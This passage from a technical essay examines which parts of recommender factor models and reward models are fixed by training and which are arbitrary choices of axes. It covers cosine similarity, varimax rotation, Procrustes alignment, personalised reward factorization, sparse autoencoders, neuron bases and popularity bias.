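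A unique answer is not necessarily meaningful. Stark points out that two penalties can each give a unique set of distances between users, yet the two sets can differ. Choosing a penalty therefore also means choosing which users count as similar, and developers usually make that choice for accuracy.

### Is the angle between two films meaningful?

Many systems measure the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

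cos(i, j) = qᵢ · qⱼ / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖qⱼ‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rotating the vectors doesn't change it, but stretching one coordinate can. Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the films' first coordinates by 10 and dividing the users' by 10 moves the films to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and raises the cosine to 0.98. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead gives −0.98, and all three versions predict the same ratings.

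Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed how far this can go. In their model, a user's vector is the sum of the vectors of the items that the user has consumed, and each item has a second vector that serves for recommending it. Training penalises either the product of the two item matrices or the user and item vectors separately. If D is the diagonal matrix that stretches the users' coordinates, the dot products between items become

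QD⁻²Qᵀ

and the cosines follow from these after division by the new lengths. With the penalty on the product, every such D is allowed.

When the model has as many factors as items, one permitted stretch turns Q into a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Each item then has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with every other item. By this measure, *Star Wars* is no more similar to its sequel than to *The Sound of Music*, although the model's recommendations are unchanged. Another permitted stretch gives different item similarities and makes the cosine between two users equal to the cosine between their raw viewing records, as if training had found no patterns.

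Real recommenders have far fewer factors than items, so Steck and colleagues also ran a simulation. They randomly assigned 1,000 items to 5 clusters and gave each item a baseline popularity. 20,000 simulated users then picked items based on this popularity and their own preferences among the clusters. Steck and colleagues trained models with 50 factors on these choices and checked whether cosines were high within clusters and low between them. With the penalty on the product, three moderate stretches produced very different similarity patterns, and the separate penalty produced yet another. They compared the results in images, without accuracy figures, so the comparison shows how much the cosines vary but not which version people should use.

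The separate penalty determines the cosines, but the researchers leave open whether those are the best ones. They also mention an earlier experimental finding that penalising the product gives more accurate predictions on new data, so a developer who cares most about accuracy may choose the more ambiguous model. One of their remedies is to compare users by their rows in the predicted table PQᵀ, which no choice of A can alter. For neural networks in general, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) likewise recommends relying on quantities that stay the same under changes of description with no observable effect. Its title takes the term for such changes from physics.

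*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the derivation but attributes the problem to the training, not the cosine. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not fix it, because any stretch has already changed their directions. Bouhsine proposes keeping every item vector at length 1 throughout training, as several systems that learn from matching pairs, such as images and their captions, do. A stretch would then give some vectors the wrong length, so the constraint rules it out.

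In proving this last step, Bouhsine overlooks that changes in different coordinates can cancel. For example, items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. This cancellation requires a special arrangement of items, which is very unlikely in a catalogue of thousands of items in varied directions. In practice, then, normalising during training removes the freedom to stretch.

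Factors on a sphere can still be rotated, because a sphere is the same in every direction. Bouhsine considers this an advantage, since no direction has a special status. The similarity of two films is then well defined, but the seventh factor is as arbitrary as before. We also still need to test whether people would agree that films with a high cosine are alike.

### Rules for choosing axes

The fit to the ratings does not determine the axes, so an analyst who wants to name individual factors needs a rule for choosing them, and every commonly used rule adds an assumption.

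The simplest way to choose a rotation is to order the axes by variance. The singular value decomposition of PQᵀ does this, ranking the axes by how much of the predicted table each accounts for. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, describe how to compute it from a small matrix with one row and one column per factor, without forming the full table. The result is unique except for signs if all the singular values differ. Anyone who names these axes assumes that the tastes are perpendicular and differ clearly in strength.

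When two singular values are close, small changes in the data can turn the axes a lot. Suppose vectors vary along three axes with variances of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, and new data adds 0.05 to the covariance between each pair of axes. The first two axes turn by about 22 degrees. If the second variance had been 3.0, they would have turned by only about 1.4 degrees. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) sets out, bounds the sine of the angle by the size of the disturbance divided by a gap between eigenvalues, which here are the variances. The original theorem needs a gap that involves eigenvalues estimated from the sample. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) replaces this with a gap among the true eigenvalues alone, which is easier to justify.

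The same theorem explains how a subspace can be stable while its axes are not. The stability of a single axis depends on the gap between its variance and the nearest other variance, which is 0.1 in the example. The stability of the plane containing the first two axes depends on the gap between their variances and the third, which is 3.9. The plane therefore tilts by only about one degree while the axes inside it turn by 22. Any names for the two separate axes would be unreliable, even though the model reliably recovers the two dimensions of taste that they span together.

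Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, is the most popular way to rotate factors. If zᵢₗ is the value of row i on axis l, it chooses the rotation that maximises

Σₗ [mean of zᵢₗ⁴ − (mean of zᵢₗ²)²]

where the means run over the rows. The sum is large when each axis has a few large values and many near zero. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.5.

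Statisticians have long objected that this is cosmetic. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors follow a normal distribution, all rotations fit the data equally well. Textbooks reported this result but still recommended rotation, because rotated factors were easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that the practice was sound, at least for the right kind of data. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that the joint distribution of independent variables looks the same from every angle only if the variables are normal. Independent factors with any other distribution produce a cloud of points with a visible orientation. Rotating the factors still changes no prediction, but if they are assumed to be independent, the shape of the cloud can show where the axes belong.

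Varimax needs factors with heavy tails, meaning a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. Rohe and Zeng prove that, with unlimited data and independent factors of this kind, varimax recovers the true factors except for their order and signs. They extend the result to large, noisy tables under further conditions. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3 if its kurtosis exists. For example, a feature that is 1 for a tenth of films and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of about 8.1. So if the underlying factors are mostly zero, rotating towards many zeros can recover them as well as make the table easier to read.

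One of their examples is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles by 102,660 words. They computed 50 principal components, discarded 12 that a few unusual articles dominated, and kept the 8 strongest of the rest. In plots of one component against another, the articles formed streaks radiating from the centre, and varimax aligned these streaks with the axes. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had recommended looking for such streaks decades earlier. He wrote that a plot whose points filled a circle evenly "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

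Independence is a strong assumption. If people who like horror also tend to like thrillers, those two tastes are not independent, and varimax may not align an axis with either. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han, 2022) derives conditions under which varimax works or fails in two other difficult settings, when the tails are only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's and when the number of factors grows with the data. It leaves the exact boundary between success and failure as an open problem.

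Other methods look for zeros directly and allow the factors to be correlated. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, choose the axes that minimise

Σ |λⱼₖ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

where the loading λⱼₖ links measured variable j to factor k, much as a film's coordinate links it to a factor. If every variable truly depends on at most one factor, and every factor has some variable that depends on it, this rule recovers the true loadings except for order and sign. Few films would meet that condition. With looser structure, the answer can depend on p. In an example with seven variables and two factors, p = 0.5 recovered the true loadings, whereas p = 1 chose different axes with fewer zeros. Liu and colleagues report that the two usually give similar results in practice, and they recommend starting with p = 1 because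 it is easier to compute.

Non-negative factorization assumes that tastes add up and never cancel. This rules out most rotations, because they would make some coordinate negative, but it still allows stretching. Stark gives the example of a user at (1, ε, …, ε), where ε is tiny. The first factor seems to describe this user almost completely, but a permitted stretch moves them to (ε, …, ε, 1), and then the last factor seems to describe them instead. Penalising the size of the vectors prevents this.

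Stark's own model goes further and treats each user's vector as a probability distribution, with coordinates that add up to 1. He proves that the model is unique, apart from the order of the factors, when there are as many factors as rating levels, the users' rating probabilities are known, and for each film and each rating some user is certain to give that rating. Such users force the vectors into the corners of the permitted region, where they can't rotate. Ordinary ratings are far from meeting this condition, and if all the vectors lie well inside the region, small rotations remain possible.

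### Comparing two runs

Developers retrain recommenders regularly, which offers a practical test of whether a factor keeps its meaning. Zielnicki and Hsiao, who work at Netflix, compared three versions of a recommender trained on data from periods two weeks apart. For each user and item, they measured the cosine between its vectors in the first version and a later one, both before and after rotating the later version to fit the first:

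| Average cosine with the first version | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Same user, two weeks later | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| Same user, four weeks later | 0.014 | 0.75 |
| Same item, two weeks later | 0.042 | 0.82 |
| Same item, four weeks later | 0.095 | 0.82 |

Before rotation, a film's vector was almost unrelated to the same film's vector two weeks earlier. Someone who had named the factors in the first version would have had to name them again in the next. Ordering each version's axes by variance did not make the versions compatible, because the pattern of variances differed between versions.

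The rotation they used solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Given item matrices Q₁ and Q₂ with the same items in the same order, the task is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖Q₁R − Q₂‖². This takes one singular value decomposition, Q₁ᵀQ₂ = LΣMᵀ, which gives R = LMᵀ.

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved when this will succeed. Suppose that the dot product between two items differs from one run to the other by δ on average (the square root of the mean squared difference). After the best rotation, the mean squared distance between an item's two vectors is then at most

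√(2k) · δ

for k factors. With 50 factors and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1, which for vectors of length 1 means an average cosine of at least 0.95. Runs that agree about how items relate to each other must therefore agree about the vectors, apart from a rotation or reflection.

They tested the method on 25 million MovieLens ratings, training a new factorization for each of four consecutive months on the ratings from the previous six months. For the 5,000 most-rated films, they checked whether a film's aligned vector from a later month had the same 100 most similar films among the first month's vectors. The comparison failed without alignment, and rotation did better than every alternative they tried, including an unrestricted linear map. Such a map can always bring the two sets of vectors at least as close together as a rotation can, but it distorts the relations among the films.

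This procedure rotates one run to fit the other, so it would produce the same high cosine even if every axis had moved, and the score is therefore not evidence that the axes are stable. To test the axes, we have to apply the chosen rule, such as varimax, to each run separately and only then look for matches. Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson (2021), in *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching*, do this for the thousands of samples that a Bayesian factor analysis produces. They apply varimax to every sample, pick one as a reference, and pair each factor in the other samples with the nearest reference factor or its negative, using each reference factor at most once. This matching can change only the order and signs of the factors, so any remaining difference between paired factors is a real disagreement about the axes.

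The subspaces found by two runs can be compared by their principal angles, which don't change when the factors are rotated or stretched. To compute these angles, we replace the columns of each item matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space, and call the results N₁ and N₂. The singular values of N₁ᵀN₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. If all the cosines are close to 1, the two runs have found nearly the same subspace.

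A fitted rotation can also produce some agreement by chance, especially when there are many factors and few items. Fitting the rotation on one set of vectors and testing it on another guards against this. The Netflix figures include such a test, because Zielnicki and Hsiao computed the rotation from the items alone, and the users' cosines rose just as sharply. Repeating the fit with the items of one run in shuffled order would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

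When two runs share a subspace but not its axes, an analyst can still use information from outside the model to define a direction, such as the one that best separates horror films from all others. That direction rotates with the vectors, so it picks out the same films regardless of how the axes are oriented.

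## Which parts of a reward model are fixed by training, and which are a choice of axes?

A recommender learns user vectors and item vectors, and rotating both sets together changes none of its predictions. An ordinary reward model has one taste vector, w, and a network that computes h from the text. Both are fixed once training ends, so w · h has one value for each response. An analyst can still go wrong by reading a preference into something the comparisons did not determine, or into axes the analyst chose.

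| | Do the comparisons settle it? | Does the trained network settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap between two responses like those compared | Yes | Yes |
| Score gap between responses to different prompts | No | Yes, but arbitrarily |
| Part of w along which compared responses never differ | No | Yes, but arbitrarily |
| Division of a score into named parts | No | No, it depends on the axes |

### What the comparisons settle

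Adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the reward model's scores doesn't change the comparisons between responses. In the formula for the language model's new probabilities, it multiplies the weight of every response to x by exp(β c(x)), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. In the ideal case, then, c(x) has no effect on what the language model learns. It can still mislead an auditor who averages scores over prompts. If answers to medical questions score 3 points higher than answers about cooking, the difference may be an accident of training rather than a preference for medicine.

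Gaps in the data can also leave the relative scores of different kinds of response undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed list of items, the comparisons determine the scores up to one constant only if chains of wins lead from every item to every other. A reward model generalises from text, so it doesn't need a chain for each response, but it does need comparisons that link the features in question. If annotators compared poems only with poems and essays only with essays, the data don't fix the score gap between a poem and an essay, and the gap depends on how the network generalises.

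Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, where the distance counts each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Suppose that 80 percent of people prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and 80 percent prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, all three responses get the same score. With the same preferences but eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A scores about 1.1 above B and 0.5 above C, although most people prefer C to A.

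They also describe a case in which the model fits exactly. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, the score that training recovers is

r(x, y) = ln(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x))

plus a constant for each prompt. Developers can create this situation deliberately, by taking the good responses from one generator and the bad ones from another. The score then measures how much more likely the first generator is to write a given text, and any habit that distinguishes the two generators will affect it, whether or not people care about that habit.

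### Directions that no comparison tested

The loss depends on w only through the product w · (h⁺ − h⁻). If a direction u is perpendicular to all of these differences, adding a multiple of u to w does not change the loss. Suppose a developer freezes the network and fits a w with 4,096 coordinates to 1,000 comparisons. The differences span at most 1,000 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,096 directions free. A larger dataset may leave no direction completely free, but the compared responses will usually differ very little along many directions, so the evidence about those directions is weak.

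The component of w along a free direction u keeps its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it to zero, because each update moves w along the difference between two compared responses. Suppose all the compared responses are in English, and French responses lie 4 units further along u. If w started with a component of 0.5 along u, French responses get 2 extra points that don't come from any annotator's judgment. When the rest of the network is also learning, French responses may shift in other ways too, but no comparison corrects the result.

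Comparisons can measure annotators' preference about a feature only if the compared responses differ on that feature. In this example they can't measure a preference about language, so an auditor who finds a language preference in w has learned about the starting values or pretraining, not about the annotators.

### One score, many ways to divide it

A given network assigns each response a single score. To divide that score into parts, we have to choose a set of directions in which to write h, and the division depends on the whole set. For example, if w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), the score is 4. If the first axis stands for politeness and the second for length, politeness contributes 3 and length 1.

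An analyst could keep the politeness direction (1, 0) but replace the length direction with (1, 1), because long answers in this data tend to be polite. The same h is then 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), and the contributions are 2 and 2. Politeness contributes one point less than before, although neither its direction nor the score has changed. An analyst could also use w as one axis and make the others perpendicular to it. The w axis would then account for the entire score, but this would not explain why the answer received that score.

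### Personalised reward models bring the freedom back

Reward models that learn a separate set of weights for each user have the same ambiguity as recommenders. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe one called PReF. A network turns a prompt and response into J base rewards φ(x, y), each user i has J weights λᵢ, and the user's reward is

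rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

The table of preference probabilities is σ(ΛᵀΦ), where each column of Λ holds one user's weights and each column of Φ holds the differences in base rewards for one pair of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that an invertible matrix R can transform the weights and the base rewards together without changing this table, just as with film ratings. Users' choices therefore cannot show which J base rewards are the right ones, however many users there are.

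Because of this ambiguity, either the weights or the base rewards tended to become very large in training. To address this, the team first applied a singular value decomposition to the table of observed choices and trained the network to reproduce the resulting factors. They then refined the weights and the network together by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on the squared length of the users' weights. Leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made the results vary more between runs.

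As in a recommender, the penalty still allows rotations. In theory it doesn't fix the scale either, because halving all the weights and doubling all the base rewards always lowers the penalty. The starting point and the limited length of training presumably keep the scale reasonable. R cannot change the number of independent base rewards the data support. On one dataset, accuracy improved little beyond six base rewards, and the singular values of the table of choices levelled off at about the same number.

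To fit a new user, PReF holds the base rewards constant and has the user compare pairs of responses, each chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Most of the evidence comes from simulated people. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits from a list of seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. After 10 answers from a new simulated user, personalised responses beat unpersonalised ones 83 percent of the time.

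Shenfeld and colleagues also tested 28 volunteers, using base rewards learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set their weights and 15 more to test the result. In the test, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77). But the personalised responses were revisions of the default ones, so people may have liked the revisions for reasons unrelated to their own weights. Giving some volunteers responses chosen with another person's weights would have shown whether their own weights mattered.

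To interpret the base rewards, the team computed their principal components and had GPT-4 label each one from the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits used in the simulation. Rotating the base rewards would not change these labels, because the components would rotate with them, but rescaling one base reward could change the components and their order. The match with known traits is encouraging, but GPT-4 chose each label after seeing the extreme responses, much as people had labeled film factors after seeing the extreme films.

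*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, which uses the same architecture, suggests that each learned dimension can be read as a criterion that people apply. Its experiments give a reason to doubt this. The simulated raters liked or disliked 13 known features of a response, but the model performed best on varied tastes when it had 32 or more dimensions. That many dimensions cannot match 13 criteria one to one, and nothing in the training would make them match even if there were exactly 13 dimensions.

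LoRe, the low-rank model by Bose and colleagues, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does the same and describes each base reward as a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. But the axes can still move if no user puts all their weight on one base reward, as in Stark's recommender, where each user's coordinates add up to 1. Suppose there are two base rewards, r₁ and r₂, and every user's weight on r₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7. We can replace them with 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂. Each user's new weights are still non-negative and add up to 1, and the predictions are the same. A user whose weights were 0.7 and 0.3 now has weights of 1 and 0, and appears to care about only one style.

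Extra assumptions about the users help only partly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under such assumptions, a model can separate the variables that everybody's reward depends on from spurious ones. But it recovers the first group only as a whole, up to an invertible transformation, so the individual variables stay mixed.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. They convert both into directions in hidden-state space that no choice of R can alter, and interpret those directions instead of single base rewards. On real choices by 200 users in the Community Alignment dataset, their model predicted new choices with about 67 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the reward model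 it started from. Deleting all the personal deviations changed their model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Personal directions also showed no benefit on PRISM, a dataset of choices by about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The method can find such directions when they exist. With simulated users who had known and conflicting tastes, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM hidden states raised accuracy from 54 to 83 percent. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the hidden states encode differently.

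Shenfeld and colleagues reported clear gains on PRISM, but they used a language model to simulate the choices of 50 users for each pair of responses, because the original participants rarely judged the same responses. The two results are therefore compatible, since factorization recovers tastes that were built into a simulation, and real annotators may not differ so neatly. On Community Alignment, LoRe did worse than the original reward model, with an accuracy of 99.5 percent on its training data and 61 percent on new data. Eldagla and colleagues, citing correspondence with LoRe's developers, add that a bug in the released preprocessing code affected the higher accuracies published for LoRe. An analyst should therefore check that a personal factor improves predictions before asking what it means.

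### Axes from labelled ratings

One way to choose the axes is to collect ratings on named qualities. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a layer on top of the hidden state learns to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the reward is a weighted sum of the predictions. ArmoRM (Haoxiang Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 19 such outputs, including correctness, safety and code readability. A second small network sets the weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more when the prompt is dangerous.

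If output k has direction wₖ and weight gₖ(x) for prompt x, the model's reward direction for that prompt is Σ gₖ(x)wₖ. We can't rotate the 19 outputs freely, because a rotated output would no longer predict its ratings. But training can still leave the weights poorly determined. If raters who find an answer helpful nearly always call it correct too, the two outputs will be almost identical. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 then give nearly the same rewards as weights of 0.1 and 0.3, so neither pair shows that the model rewards one quality more than the other.

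MRMBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether ordinary reward models represent such qualities without having an output for each. Each of its six probing tasks tests whether a classifier can predict one quality, such as harmlessness, correctness or verbosity, from the model's representations. Reward models often did poorly on some of the tasks, which suggests that the information is absent or hard to extract. Success on a task shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the score, because the classifier may read it from a direction perpendicular to w.

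Labels also depend on who supplies them. Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared reward direction with the directions of eleven named concepts, derived from contrasting texts written by a language model. Switching to a different writer changed the concept directions by more than the alignments being measured.

### Axes from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder supplies a long list of directions without needing ratings. Putting its approximation of h into the score gives a constant, one term per entry and a remainder, and the constant cancels in a comparison. If entry j has activation fⱼ and direction dⱼ, and e is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, the score gap is

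w · (h⁺ − h⁻) = Σ (fⱼ⁺ − fⱼ⁻)(w · dⱼ) + w · (e⁺ − e⁻)

If an entry for apologies has an activation of 3 in one response and 0 in the other, and w · dⱼ is 0.2, it adds 0.6 to the score gap. The last term is worth checking because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h, not the score. An error that is small relative to h can still be large relative to the gap if it lies along w.

SARM, which Zhang and colleagues built, removes this error by making the activations the only input to the score. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states halfway up a Llama model, at the last token of each sentence. They then discarded the upper half of the network and attached a new layer that computes the score as Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of entry i and wᵢ is its learned weight. The larger of their two models has 65,536 entries, of which at most 192 are active at once. SARM doesn't use the autoencoder's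 directions, so an entry's weight no longer comes from w · dⱼ.

GPT-4o described the entries from the texts that activated them. One with a positive weight, for instance, responded to calculations and programming. The sum is exact, but the entries may be less clean than the original autoencoder's because the team froze the encoder but kept training the layers beneath it. The encoder therefore receives hidden states somewhat different from those it was trained on.

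*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing autoencoder and counts how often each entry is active in preferred and in rejected responses. It keeps the 128 entries most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. A small neural network then computes the score from the dot products of the hidden state with the directions of these 256 entries. With about 1,000 training examples, this model matched or beat most conventional reward models on tests of truthfulness and safety.

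Its scores are harder to divide among entries than SARM's because the small network can combine its inputs in non-linear ways, so an entry's contribution may depend on the others. The dot product with an entry's direction can also be nonzero when that entry is inactive. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, a hidden state equal to the second has a dot product of 0.6 with the first.

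### Do two autoencoders learn the same list?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) checked whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features when training is repeated, a test that a rotated factor would fail. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 entries each on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. An algorithm then paired each entry in the first autoencoder with one in the second to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs.

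An entry counted as shared if the algorithm matched it to the same partner using either encoder vectors or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, 42 percent of the entries were shared. The figure was 30 percent for autoencoders with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35 percent of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight.

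Many of the unmatched entries were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The closest entry in the other autoencoder was unrelated. Shared entries had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not show that another run would find the same entry.

Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. Larger lists agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the activations agreed more than the newer kind, which keeps a set number of the largest activations. Earlier studies of the older kind, with smaller lists, had found more than 90 percent of entries in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can behave well and still fail to reproduce their features,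 so more data does not fully solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's list as a useful way to divide up the space rather than as an inventory of what the network uses.

### Axes from the network's own neurons

Using neurons as the axes requires no second network. A neuron is one hidden unit in the feedforward part of a layer, and it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that passes from layer to layer (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The total also includes the initial word vectors and the output of the attention layers. If neuron n has activation aₙ and output vector vₙ, its direct contribution to a reward score is aₙ(w · vₙ). This expression leaves out the neuron's effect on later layers and the rescaling that most networks apply to the total at the end.

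Rotating the axes of the neurons would change what the network computes, unlike rotating the axes of a factorization. A typical simple neuron replaces negative values with zero, one coordinate at a time. Applied to (1, −1), this gives (1, 0). If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (0, −1.41), which become (0, 0) and are still (0, 0) when we turn the axes back. Training therefore fixes the axes of the neurons, apart from their order and scale.

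That doesn't make them meaningful. Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. They explained this by superposition, the idea that a network packs more concepts into a layer than it has neurons. In late 2026 several groups argued that this view was too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure.

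Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to growth by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for an analyst to ignore it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its output is consistent. In a reward model, the output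 vector matters more than the inputs for the neuron's direct contribution, because w · vₙ is the same number in both contexts.

This work concerns language models, and reward models may differ. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoder entries. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes them as sparse and predictable. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives measurements of how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 to 22 percent, while their number grew about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear function, a score that depends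 on so many of them is hard to summarise.

### Does sparsity find real units or impose them?

If a network builds its hidden states from a few active features at a time, searching for sparse directions can recover those features, just as varimax recovers factors that are mostly zero. The neuron results support this view, because the neurons turned out sparse even though training didn't penalise them for being active. The shared entries in Paulo and Belrose's experiments also support it, because two runs with different starting values are unlikely to find thousands of the same directions by chance.

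However, an autoencoder returns a sparse list of features whatever input it receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The low agreement between large autoencoders is also hard to reconcile with a single true list. Even perfect agreement would not prove that such a list exists, because a method with a strong bias can give the same wrong answer every time.

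The evidence best fits a mixture in which some directions recur because the network uses them, and the rest reflect one of many workable ways to divide up what remains. A single entry is therefore a poor unit for explaining a reward model. Two autoencoders that both rebuild h well along w will give about the same total score, but in one the score may come from a single entry for apologies, and in the other from separate entries for regret, politeness and refusals. An analyst who claims that a model rewards apologies should be able to add up the effects of all the entries that respond to apologies in each autoencoder and get about the same total.

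## Does a recommender's strongest factor measure taste or popularity?

Analysts can mislabel a direction even when every training run recovers it. A recommender's strongest factor may mostly reflect how many people chose each item, though it looks like the main dimension of taste. This popularity confound can arise even when users have no individual tastes.

### A strong factor without any taste

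Suppose users differ only in how active they are, and items differ only in how popular they are. If user u has activity aᵤ and item i has popularity bᵢ, the chance that u picks i is aᵤbᵢ:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average user | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Heavy user | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Every row is a multiple of (4, 2, 1), so the table has rank one. A single factor reproduces it exactly, and its item vector is the list of popularities.

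Users' actual choices vary randomly around these expected values, but the variation is spread over many directions, with little in any one of them. If 10,000 users each pick each of 1,000 equally popular items with probability 0.05, the resulting table is filled by chance but still has one dominant factor. Its singular value is about 158, while the largest singular value from the random variation alone would be about 29.

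Item offsets fitted to star ratings do not remove this factor, because they don't measure how many people watched each item. In a table of clicks or purchases, an item's column total shows only how often the item was chosen.

### How closely the leading factor follows popularity

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, measured the effect in three kinds of recommender: ordinary matrix factorization, LightGCN and XSimGCL. LightGCN repeatedly blends each user's vector with those of the items the user chose, and each item's vector with those of its users. XSimGCL adds a contrastive training step to a network of this kind. The team trained each recommender with three losses on film ratings from MovieLens, reviews from the Chinese site Douban and reading records from the news site Globo.com. They then computed the singular value decomposition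 of the predicted scores and compared the first item vector, q₁, with r, the vector of how many users had chosen each item. The cosine between them was above 0.98 in every case.

For MovieLens and Douban, Lin and colleagues counted every rating, from one star to five, as a choice. The first factor therefore reflected how often people had rated a film, regardless of whether they liked it.

A high cosine is less surprising here than for arbitrary vectors, because popularity counts are never negative and q₁ has the same sign for nearly all items. Counts of 10, 5, 1, 1 and 1 have a cosine of 0.71 even with a vector of five equal values. The most popular items also dominate the cosine, so it depends little on the order of the rest. Still, 0.98 is too high for the shared signs to be the whole explanation.

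The team also proved a theorem for data that follow a power law, in which the g-th most popular item has a number of choices proportional to g^(−α). If the model has enough capacity and α is greater than 2, then

cos(r, q₁) ≥ √((2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α))

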